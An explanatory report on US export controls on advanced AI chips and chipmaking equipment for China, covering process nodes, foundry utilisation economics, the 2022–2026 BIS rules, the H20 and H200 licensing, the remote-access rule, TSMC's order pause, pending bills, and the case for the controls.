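# US export controls on advanced chips, Chinese output of older chips, and dependence on TSMC

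## Chip generations, foundries and why factories must run full

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. The restrictions cover the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and the machines needed to make those processors. Other US measures, mainly tariffs and limits on government purchasing, target the older and cheaper chips that China produces in growing numbers. American companies design most of the leading AI chips but rely on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture them. Supporters and critics of US policy disagree about whether the export controls have slowed China, whether older chips give Beijing leverage, what the loss of TSMC's Taiwan factories would cost, and whether subsidies and tariffs can rebuild production in the United States.

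A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors (tiny electrical switches) wired into circuits. A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of a chip at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, usually 8 or 12 inches across. Fabs count their output in wafers and set their prices per wafer.

### What a node is, and where the borders fall

A node is a generation of chipmaking process, named after a length in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. The name used to match real dimensions on the chip, and Samuel K. Moore explains how that changed in *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Through the 1970s and 1980s, it matched both the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the flow of current, and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Each generation cut both lengths by about 30 percent, which roughly halved the area of a transistor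 (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and let twice as many fit on the chip. In the mid-1990s chipmakers began to shrink the gate faster than everything else, and the "130 nm" process had 70 nm gates. By 2011 Intel's "22 nm" process had gates of 26 nm and a wire half-spacing of 40 nm.

Process names also differ between companies. WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology, treats Intel's 10 nm process as comparable to other makers' 7 nm. A smaller number still means a newer and denser process within one company's range, but it is little use for comparing companies without a measured density or performance figure.

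The usual cutoff for "older" chips, 28 nm, has a physical basis. For decades transistors were flat. As they shrank, current leaked through them when they were switched off, so chipmakers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin so that the gate can control it from several sides. Intel made the change at 22 nm and the large foundries at what they called 16 nm or 14 nm, which left 28 nm as the last flat generation to sell in very large volume. Going smaller also meant printing the finest layers in more than one pass, which raised the cost, so designers who did not need the extra density had good reason to stay at 28 nm. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that subsidises chip factories and research, later used 28 nm in its definition of a "legacy" logic chip.

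Export controls use a different dividing line. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, in its annual report for 2025, describes the US rules as aimed at 16/14 nm FinFET processes and anything smaller. Naming the transistor type is useful because the nanometre figure is not a real measurement, while an inspector can see a fin under a microscope. Processes around 22 and 20 nm fall between the two lines and are neither clearly old nor clearly controlled. The industry also divides processes differently. 丰宁 (2026) reports in *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨* that TSMC's planned prices for 2027 group 16 nm and 12 nm with the mature processes and start the advanced tier at 7 nm. Here, "leading-edge" means 7 nm and below, and "older" means 28 nm and above.

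### Which products use which chips

Phones and AI accelerators (processors built for the arithmetic of AI models) use the newest nodes because both need as much computation as possible from limited power. Samsung makes its Exynos 2600 phone processor on its 2 nm process, SF2, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026). Electronics360, citing the market research firm TrendForce, reports that demand for AI chips has filled TSMC's 5 and 4 nm lines through 2026.

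Most other electronics don't need such transistors. A chip that controls a motor or steadies a power supply has to withstand voltages that would destroy a 5 nm transistor. Sensors, radios, displays and simple controllers also work well when made with processes that are decades old. When the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a trade investigation into China's older chips in late 2024, it listed the industries it was worried about: defence, cars, medical devices, aerospace, telecommunications, power generation and the electrical grid.

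The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, surveyed 97 companies that put chips into their products. The average car they described contained more than 1,700 chips, according to BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. These parts are cheap, but a carmaker cannot ship a car without them, and shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic pushed up the prices of cars, appliances and medical devices. Buyers cannot easily switch suppliers. 丰宁 notes that once a customer has certified a chip for cars or industrial equipment, changing factories means redesigning the product and certifying it again, and that a new production line for such specialised processes takes two or three years to build.

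AI data centres link the markets for old and new chips, because each accelerator needs many simpler chips to supply its power and move its data. In August 2026 Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry, said that a server with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator) needs 16,000 power-related chips, or about 220 per GPU (Nikkei Asia, *China's SMIC says AI "spillover effects" boosting peripheral chip prices*). 丰宁 puts the number of supporting chips at dozens for each AI chip. The difference probably depends on whether one counts the very simplest power components. Zhao's company sells these parts, so he had a reason to choose the higher figure. Even dozens per accelerator would create large demand for older chips, because customers buy accelerators by the million.

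The dependence affects even TSMC's plans. TSMC wants to reduce its older 12-inch capacity, but TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) describes it as moving cautiously, over one to three years. One reason is that its customers for advanced chips still need the older lines for companion parts, such as the controllers that let an operator manage a server remotely.

Not every older chip benefits from AI demand. The supporting parts mostly come from processes between about 180 and 45 nm. 丰宁 reports Zhao's view that AI directly raises demand for advanced logic and very old analog processes, while 40 nm and 28 nm gain only when the other lines fill up and orders spill over. The server controllers TrendForce describes may be an exception. A statement about "older chips" as a whole can hide quite different conditions at 28 nm and 180 nm.

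### From design to finished accelerator

An AI accelerator passes through several companies, and often several countries, before it reaches a data centre.

American firms lead in chip design. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators, and Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are developing their own. Their engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, most of it from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA.

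A fab needs machines to print, deposit, etch and inspect dozens of layers. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns with light. Its most precise deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nm. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which no other company makes, use 13.5 nm. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in most of the other equipment. The wavelength does not strictly limit how small a pattern a machine can print. Moore points out that chipmakers pushed the 193 nm machines well past their supposed limits at a tolerable cost. A country without EUV can try to do the same.

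**Fabrication.** Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments both design and make chips. Nvidia and AMD own no fabs and instead hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. This spares designers the cost of a factory and lets the foundry fill one factory with orders from many designers. TSMC is by far the largest foundry, with 73% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. GlobalFoundries names TSMC, Taiwan's UMC and China's SMIC as its main competitors, and says five major foundries earn the vast majority of worldwide foundry revenue. Fewer companies compete at the newest nodes. GlobalFoundries stopped work on 7 nm in 2018, leaving TSMC, Samsung and Intel to pursue later generations, with SMIC trying to follow.

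**Memory.** An accelerator can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung dominate HBM, and the American company Micron is third. HBM also depends on foundries, because each stack sits on a logic chip called a base die. SK Hynix buys its base dies only from TSMC, though 丰宁 cites a Korean press report that SK Hynix is considering Intel as a second source.

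The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit with thousands of fine connections between them. TSMC leads in packaging AI accelerators, while ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are the largest packaging firms overall. A processor made in Arizona may therefore still have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use it.

### Why a fab must run full

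A fab costs billions of dollars to build and equip, and most of its yearly cost stays the same however many wafers it makes. GlobalFoundries tells investors that such costs do not generally decline when customers order less. The owner therefore cares most about utilisation, the share of the fab's capacity that is in use.

A hypothetical fab has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and capacity for 500,000 wafers a year. At 95% utilisation it makes 475,000 wafers, and each carries about $2,105 of fixed cost. At 70% it makes 350,000, and each carries about $2,857. The fixed cost per wafer is $752, or 36%, higher because the same total is spread over fewer wafers.

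Suppose each wafer also needs $1,000 of materials, chemicals and power, and sells for $3,400. Then a glut cuts orders to 70% of capacity, and the owner considers lowering the price by $400, to $3,000.

| Situation | Price per wafer | Utilisation | Yearly result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal year | $3,400 | 95% | $140 million profit |
| Glut, price held | $3,400 | 70% | $160 million loss |
| Price cut, orders return | $3,000 | 95% | $50 million loss |
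| Every fab cuts, orders do not return | $3,000 | 70% | $300 million loss |

If the cut wins back enough orders, the loss shrinks from $160 million to $50 million, so cutting looks sensible to each owner. But rivals also have fabs to fill, and when they match the cut and total demand grows little, everyone ends up in the last row. Closing for the year would be worse, because the $1 billion of fixed cost remains. Any price above $1,000 more than covers the cost of making one more wafer, so prices in a glut can fall a long way before a fab stops production.

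SMIC's accounts offer a rough check on the mechanism. Its utilisation rose from 93.7% to 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew by $184 million over the previous quarter while the cost of sales fell slightly, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). The product mix also changed, so fuller lines do not explain the whole improvement. Depreciation and amortisation, which spread the price of buildings and machines over their working lives, made up about 42% of the cost of sales. That is well below the fixed share in the example, though some of SMIC's other costs, such as salaries, are also slow to fall.

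Foundry orders fell in 2023 as customers who had placed duplicate orders during the pandemic shortage spent months using up their stock. Utilisation of 8-inch lines dropped to 50–60% in the second half of the year, according to TrendForce figures reported by TechPowerUp (2023). TrendForce wrote that UMC had reportedly cut its 12-inch prices by 10–15% on average and its 8-inch prices by 20%. TrendForce's *UMC, VIS, PSMC Cut Prices for Mature Process Wafers to Boost Production* (2023) describes foundries deepening their cuts for fear that cheaper competitors would take their orders and leave their fabs even emptier. Low Chinese prices drew customers away from Samsung, GlobalFoundries and UMC, and Texas Instruments added to the pressure with a price war in power-management chips.

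Long-term contracts soften such a slump only partly. GlobalFoundries renegotiated several in 2025, and some customers came away with lower prices or smaller commitments.

A subsidy can cover the loss in the last row of the table. If a government gives one of two identical fabs $300 million a year, that fab breaks even at $3,000 a wafer and 70% utilisation, while its rival loses $300 million. The rival may keep running for some years because it has already paid for its machines, but it will struggle to justify new ones. The subsidised fab can replace equipment and expand, so it has the capacity to take the orders when demand recovers. A government can cause this outcome without intending to, if it wants more domestic production and keeps paying through the glut.

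Some American chip suppliers say they already feel the effect, and several blamed subsidies in the BIS survey for Chinese competitors' very low prices. Where suppliers could compare prices, the median wafer cost 10% less at a Chinese-owned foundry than at an alternative outside China. The price gap alone does not show how much is due to subsidies and how much to lower operating costs. Foundries outside China receive subsidies too. GlobalFoundries, which warns its investors about Chinese state support, has an agreement for up to $1.5 billion in CHIPS Act grants, and a US tax credit covered a quarter of its American capital investment in 2025. But those payments are for building and equipping fabs, and they do not rise when orders fall.

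## How the US controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines work

A company needs a licence from BIS to send a controlled chip or chipmaking machine to China. For most of the period since 2022, BIS has reviewed applications for the most advanced items under a "presumption of denial", meaning that refusal is the default. Under the milder standard, "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application on its facts. Much of the policy fight of 2025 and 2026 was over which chips should get case-by-case review.

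US rules can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Shanghai. BIS claims authority over such goods through the foreign direct product rule, which covers items made abroad with American technology, software or machines. Every leading foundry uses American equipment, and most chip designers use American software, so the rule covers nearly all leading-edge chips. BIS can require a licence because of the item, the buyer or the intended use. It keeps an "Entity List" of firms whose purchases need special permission. BIS added many of the later rules because companies had found legal ways around earlier ones.

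### October 2022: chips by performance, factories by process

BIS released the first rule of the current series on 7 October 2022 and revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 rule had one test for chips and another for factories.

A chip needed a licence for China if it reached 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles:

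TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP, so a seller can't change a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. Nvidia's data sheets often list double the speed that the regulations count, because the listed speed includes a shortcut that lets the chip skip half of the arithmetic when many of the numbers are zero.

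| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Nearest limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Just under 2,400 (2023 rule) |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Just over 4,800 (2022 rule) |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Under 21,000 (January 2026 rule) |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | Just under 21,000 (January 2026 rule) |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Well over 21,000 (January 2026 rule) |

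The factory test used process generations. A supplier needed a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary spare part, if it knew that a fab in China would use the item to make any of these:

- logic chips with FinFET or newer transistors, or at 16/14 nm or below;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND, the memory that stores files, with 128 layers or more.

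The rule set the limit for NAND memory in layers because manufacturers increase capacity by stacking cells upwards, and a limit in nanometres would miss most of that progress. The rule also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping a fab making chips beyond the rule's limits, which cut Chinese factories off from many of the engineers who installed and maintained their machines.

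Under the two tests, a Chinese designer could still order a 7 nm chip from TSMC if the chip's performance stayed under the limit and the designer was not on the Entity List, but a Chinese fab could not buy American tools to make the same chip. This difference lasted until November 2026.

### The 2023 revision

Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The A800 kept the A100's full total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, but Nvidia could sell it without a licence because the rule covered only chips that exceeded the limits on both TPP and connection speed. Nvidia later made the same change to the faster H100 to create the H800.

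In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed condition, which brought both chips under control. It also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could get round a limit on single chips by wiring together many small, efficient ones. The strictest category now covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covered weaker chips, including those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6.

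*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described the package as closing loopholes while keeping the licence requirement for all of China. BIS extended that requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate. BIS also applied its controls to some of ASML's DUV machines because they contain American parts. By then, the Netherlands and Japan had adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

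Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400, and a density of about 2.9. But it can read its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, faster than the original H100. Memory speed matters a lot when a finished AI model answers users, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so the H20 was more useful to Chinese buyers than its TPP suggests.

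### Memory, machines and the foundry presumption

BIS issued further rules in the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of the second Trump administration. *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), by the law firm Cleary, summarises them. In December 2024, BIS published the first, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). It required licences for HBM, with a limit low enough to cover every stack then in production, so China could no longer freely import stacks to mount beside its own processors.

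The same rule added 24 types of chipmaking machine to the controlled list, and BIS put 140 more firms on the Entity List. For DRAM, the rule replaced the 18 nm threshold with physical measures, such as memory cell area, that a maker can't change by renaming its process. BIS also extended its authority to foreign machines that contain American-designed chips, as nearly all modern ones do. It then exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries, on the understanding that they would run their own controls. One of the bills now in Congress mainly targets this exemption.

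A month later BIS tightened the rules for foundries. In 2024 TSMC had learned that silicon it made for another customer had ended up in an accelerator from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. A foundry sees a customer's design files but not where the chip will go, and a customer who wants to hide a powerful processor has an incentive to misdescribe it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below was a controlled data-centre processor until shown otherwise.

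There were several ways to overcome the presumption. The designer could be on a list of approved firms, or have temporary authorised status while it applied. The foundry or a trusted packaging company could also attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit separates AI chips from phone processors fairly well, since an A100 has about 54 billion transistors and an H200 about 80 billion, while most phone processors have around 20 billion. A packaging company can also check a transistor count more easily than a customer's account of what a chip is for.

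### A rule without enforcement and a rule on hold

Also in January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. Close allies would have had nearly free access. The rule would have capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, even for allies, BIS would have had to receive the buyer's written assurances before certain shipments above 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H200s) could leave.

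Companies and several allied governments objected to the rule. In May 2025, before most of it applied, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes lasting confusion over which parts still applied. BIS deleted most of the text in November 2026.

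On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed firms together hold 50% or more. Two listed firms with 30% each would bring a company under the rule. Until then, a listing had covered only the firm it named, so a legally separate subsidiary could often keep buying.

China objected strongly, and after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. The 50% test was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. Accounts written during the suspension can't show whether the test applies now, so anyone who screens Chinese customers needs to check the current regulations.

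### The H20 reversals and the H200 licences

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all. The letter also covered other chips with the H20's memory or connection speeds, which TPP does not measure. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences. In August President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips to China.

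On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25%. BIS put the change into law on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved some chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The bandwidth limit fills the gap that the H20 had exposed. The rule's examples are the H200 and the MI325X, whose TPP is less than 100 points below the limit.

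Meeting the limits only earns an application a fair hearing. The exporter must also certify several things:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and the exports will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States.
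- The buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use, and the exporter lists remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory tests the chips in the United States before export.

The volume limit applies to each product separately. If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American users, it may send up to 500,000 to China. As American customers move to newer models, their H200 purchases slow and so does the growth of China's allowance. The laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

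The milder review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from any other country and for Chinese-owned companies outside China and Macau. A Chinese firm is therefore more likely to get approval for H200s at a site in Shanghai than at one in Singapore.

Requiring the chips to be exported from the United States also helps the government collect the 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States before going to China. On entry they incur a 25% tariff, which Trump imposed in January 2026 under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, forbids fees for licence applications. An import tariff is therefore probably easier to defend in court than an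 export charge or the revenue share that Trump had announced for the H20.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. A single application can cover many thousands of chips, so the number of applications is a poor guide to the number of chips.

### Remote access: the rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent the advanced chips they were barred from buying. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips under its own name and let engineers in Beijing train models on them.

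BIS moved to close this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It announced the rule in mid-November, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny over possible diversion of chips to China. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary. The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final" rule, which lets an agency act before taking comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

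The rule mostly keeps the old position on cloud services but controls the hardware behind them. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by asking no questions. Because the requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, it can apply to a data centre in Norway or Japan, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the limits as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries.

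"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Since one H200 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, whose TPP is about the same as the H200's, using roughly 2.8 million chip-hours in all. On 760 chips, the run would have taken about five months instead of two. A firm that rents just under the limit can therefore still train a model of that size if it accepts the longer training time, but it can't come near the largest current training runs, which use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

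An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together the TPP of these sites, which share resources and balance work as one system. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 300 H200s at each of three linked sites, it provides about 4.7 million TPP per site, well below the limit, but it needs a licence because the total is about 14.2 million.

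The requirement still applies after a chip's first sale. If a data centre imports chips for a Brazilian bank and later gives them to a Chinese AI company, the change of use can require a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that served Chinese customers above the limit before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue. BIS will review applications case by case.

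BIS exempts recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, since it judges that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because the same accelerator can rank videos or train a language model, and a data-centre owner does not always know what its tenant is running.

Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that recipients will pass them on to someone else. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import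 restrictions and a lower standing in the US control system.

The text makes several claims about the legality of past arrangements in which Chinese companies rented chips abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster objects to these claims, calling them "significant but contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may have to defend what they did before November 2026 as well as what they do now.

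### TSMC's pause

The rule's change to the foundry presumption affected trade faster than its other parts. BIS removed several ways for a foundry to clear a chip when its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country that needs a licence for advanced chips. Before 19 November, TSMC could examine a Chinese customer's design, confirm that its computing power and other features fell outside the controls, and make the chip without a licence. For affected customers, TSMC must now treat any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below as controlled, whatever is in the design files, and the designer needs a licence unless an exception applies.

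TSMC responded within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the company had halted affected orders at 16 nm and below until customers obtain US licences. Those customers can generally still order at 28 nm and 40 nm if their chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC now also checks a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging firm and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Europe, Japan or the United States. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules. The Financial Times and Nikkei Asia also reported pauses, so it is fairly certain that there was a halt, though neither TSMC nor Samsung has confirmed which products it covers.

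TSMC and Samsung first mass-produced 16 nm and 14 nm chips about ten years ago. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and car chips among the products at risk. Since 2022, the 16/14 nm limit has restricted what Chinese factories can buy to make chips. It now also restricts what Chinese designers can have made abroad, including chips with a TPP far below any threshold.

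Faisal's *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (2026), a digest of reports from several news organisations, lists the phone maker Xiaomi among the affected TSMC customers and repeats a Korean report that Samsung stopped deliveries to Baidu's chip unit and to ByteDance. Industry sources in the digest expect BIS to approve phone chips after some delay. Goods already in transit on 19 November could continue under the old terms until 21 December. If BIS grants most of the consumer licences, the rule's lasting effect will be mainly on AI processors. According to The Straits Times, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements that gave them access.

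No mainland Chinese company appears on the US list of approved designers, which includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the application deadline for designers elsewhere to 31 December 2026, and an applicant can hold authorised status for 180 days afterwards. A company that misses the deadline loses the simplest way to avoid interruptions to its orders.

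### Three bills in the defence package

The controls described so far are regulations, which BIS can tighten or relax without a vote in Congress, as it did with the H20 and the H200. On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate released separate drafts of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, with identical language from three export control bills. *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) sets out the main terms of the three bills.

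The MATCH Act would give allied countries 150 days to match US controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' products, ending the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan have had since December 2024. Servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories would also require a licence. That could affect production sooner than a ban on new sales, because lithography and etching machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts, and without them a factory's existing machines would gradually produce less. Foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, including the memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run there. The rules would expire after five years. The Dutch trade minister flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill.

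The AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to deny every application to sell the most powerful AI chips to Chinese companies or companies in other countries of concern, removing the discretion officials now have under either standard of review. Its effect on the H200 arrangement depends on where the act's performance limit falls. A limit above 21,000 TPP would leave the January 2026 policy in place but prevent a future administration from extending it to chips such as the B200, while a lower limit could end H200 sales.

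The Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to start demanding proof that smugglers have not diverted chips sold legally abroad, for instance through audits or location checks. In one type of location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal travels through optical fibre. The method can show that a chip is still near its registered address, but a long delay is weak evidence that it has moved, because a slow network can also cause one.

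As of 9 December 2026, none of the three bills had become law. The defence package was still waiting for a vote, which Stan reported could come that week. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the president.

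## The case for keeping advanced chips from China

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the first of these rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind them at a technology conference. He said the United States had long used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. He replaced that standard with "as large of a lead as possible" for advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

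Under a sliding scale, the export limit rises whenever American technology improves, because last year's best chip becomes safe to sell. Sullivan's standard allows the limit to stay fixed, so the gap grows with each new American chip. The H200 policy of January 2026 partly returned to the sliding scale, since the H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Sullivan also cited Russia, where he said Western restrictions after the invasion of Ukraine had forced the military to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could "degrade" an adversary's "battlefield capabilities" over time. But Russia had lost access to ordinary chips in the middle of a war, and China makes those in large numbers, so the Russian case is a poor guide to what withholding AI accelerators would do.

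AI was only one item on Sullivan's list of important technologies. By 2025 it had become the centre of the argument, which now runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing power limits how fast a country's AI improves and how widely the country can use it.
2. Advanced AI gives a state military and intelligence advantages.
3. China cannot soon make enough accelerators for itself.
4. Withholding chips therefore buys the United States and its allies a lead, and the lead is worth what it costs.

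### Who makes the argument

The best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, called for strong controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). A year later, as the government prepared to allow H200 sales, Amodei compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The controls serve Anthropic's business as well as its stated aims, because it competes with Chinese AI companies for customers and would compete with them for chips if Nvidia could sell to them freely.

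Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have also argued for tight controls. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, has published detailed estimates of how selling chips to China would affect the American lead.

Lawmakers of both parties in Congress back the three bills in the defence package, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, champions the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still stop exports of several important tools that China can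 buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the bills momentum, so support for them doesn't prove that Congress accepts every step of the argument.

### Computing power as the bottleneck

Amodei gave the technical reasoning in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost. His argument starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI systems improve smoothly as developers put more computing into training them. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

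Better methods lower these prices. A discovery that doubles efficiency cuts the price of the 40% model to $5 million. Amodei argues that these savings lead developers to use more chips, because a more capable model is worth so much that they put the whole saving into training one. He adds that a company with more chips gains more from the same discovery. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after DeepSeek's release, as one might expect if greater efficiency reduced the need for chips.

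His figures also allow a rough estimate of how long a lead might last. Amodei guessed that training becomes about four times as efficient each year. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would need a tenfold gain to match the rival's current model:

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months

If the laboratory also doubled its stock of chips every year, its effective computing power would grow eightfold a year and the wait would fall to about 13 months. Both results are within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes as achievable. The calculation assumes that the laboratory with fewer chips finds or copies better methods as quickly as its rival. It also implies that the controls can only delay China, since better methods eventually let China match today's American models with the chips it already has.

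Supporters of the export controls expect the side with less computing power to improve its methods more slowly, because finding better methods also takes computing power. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training and running its public models.

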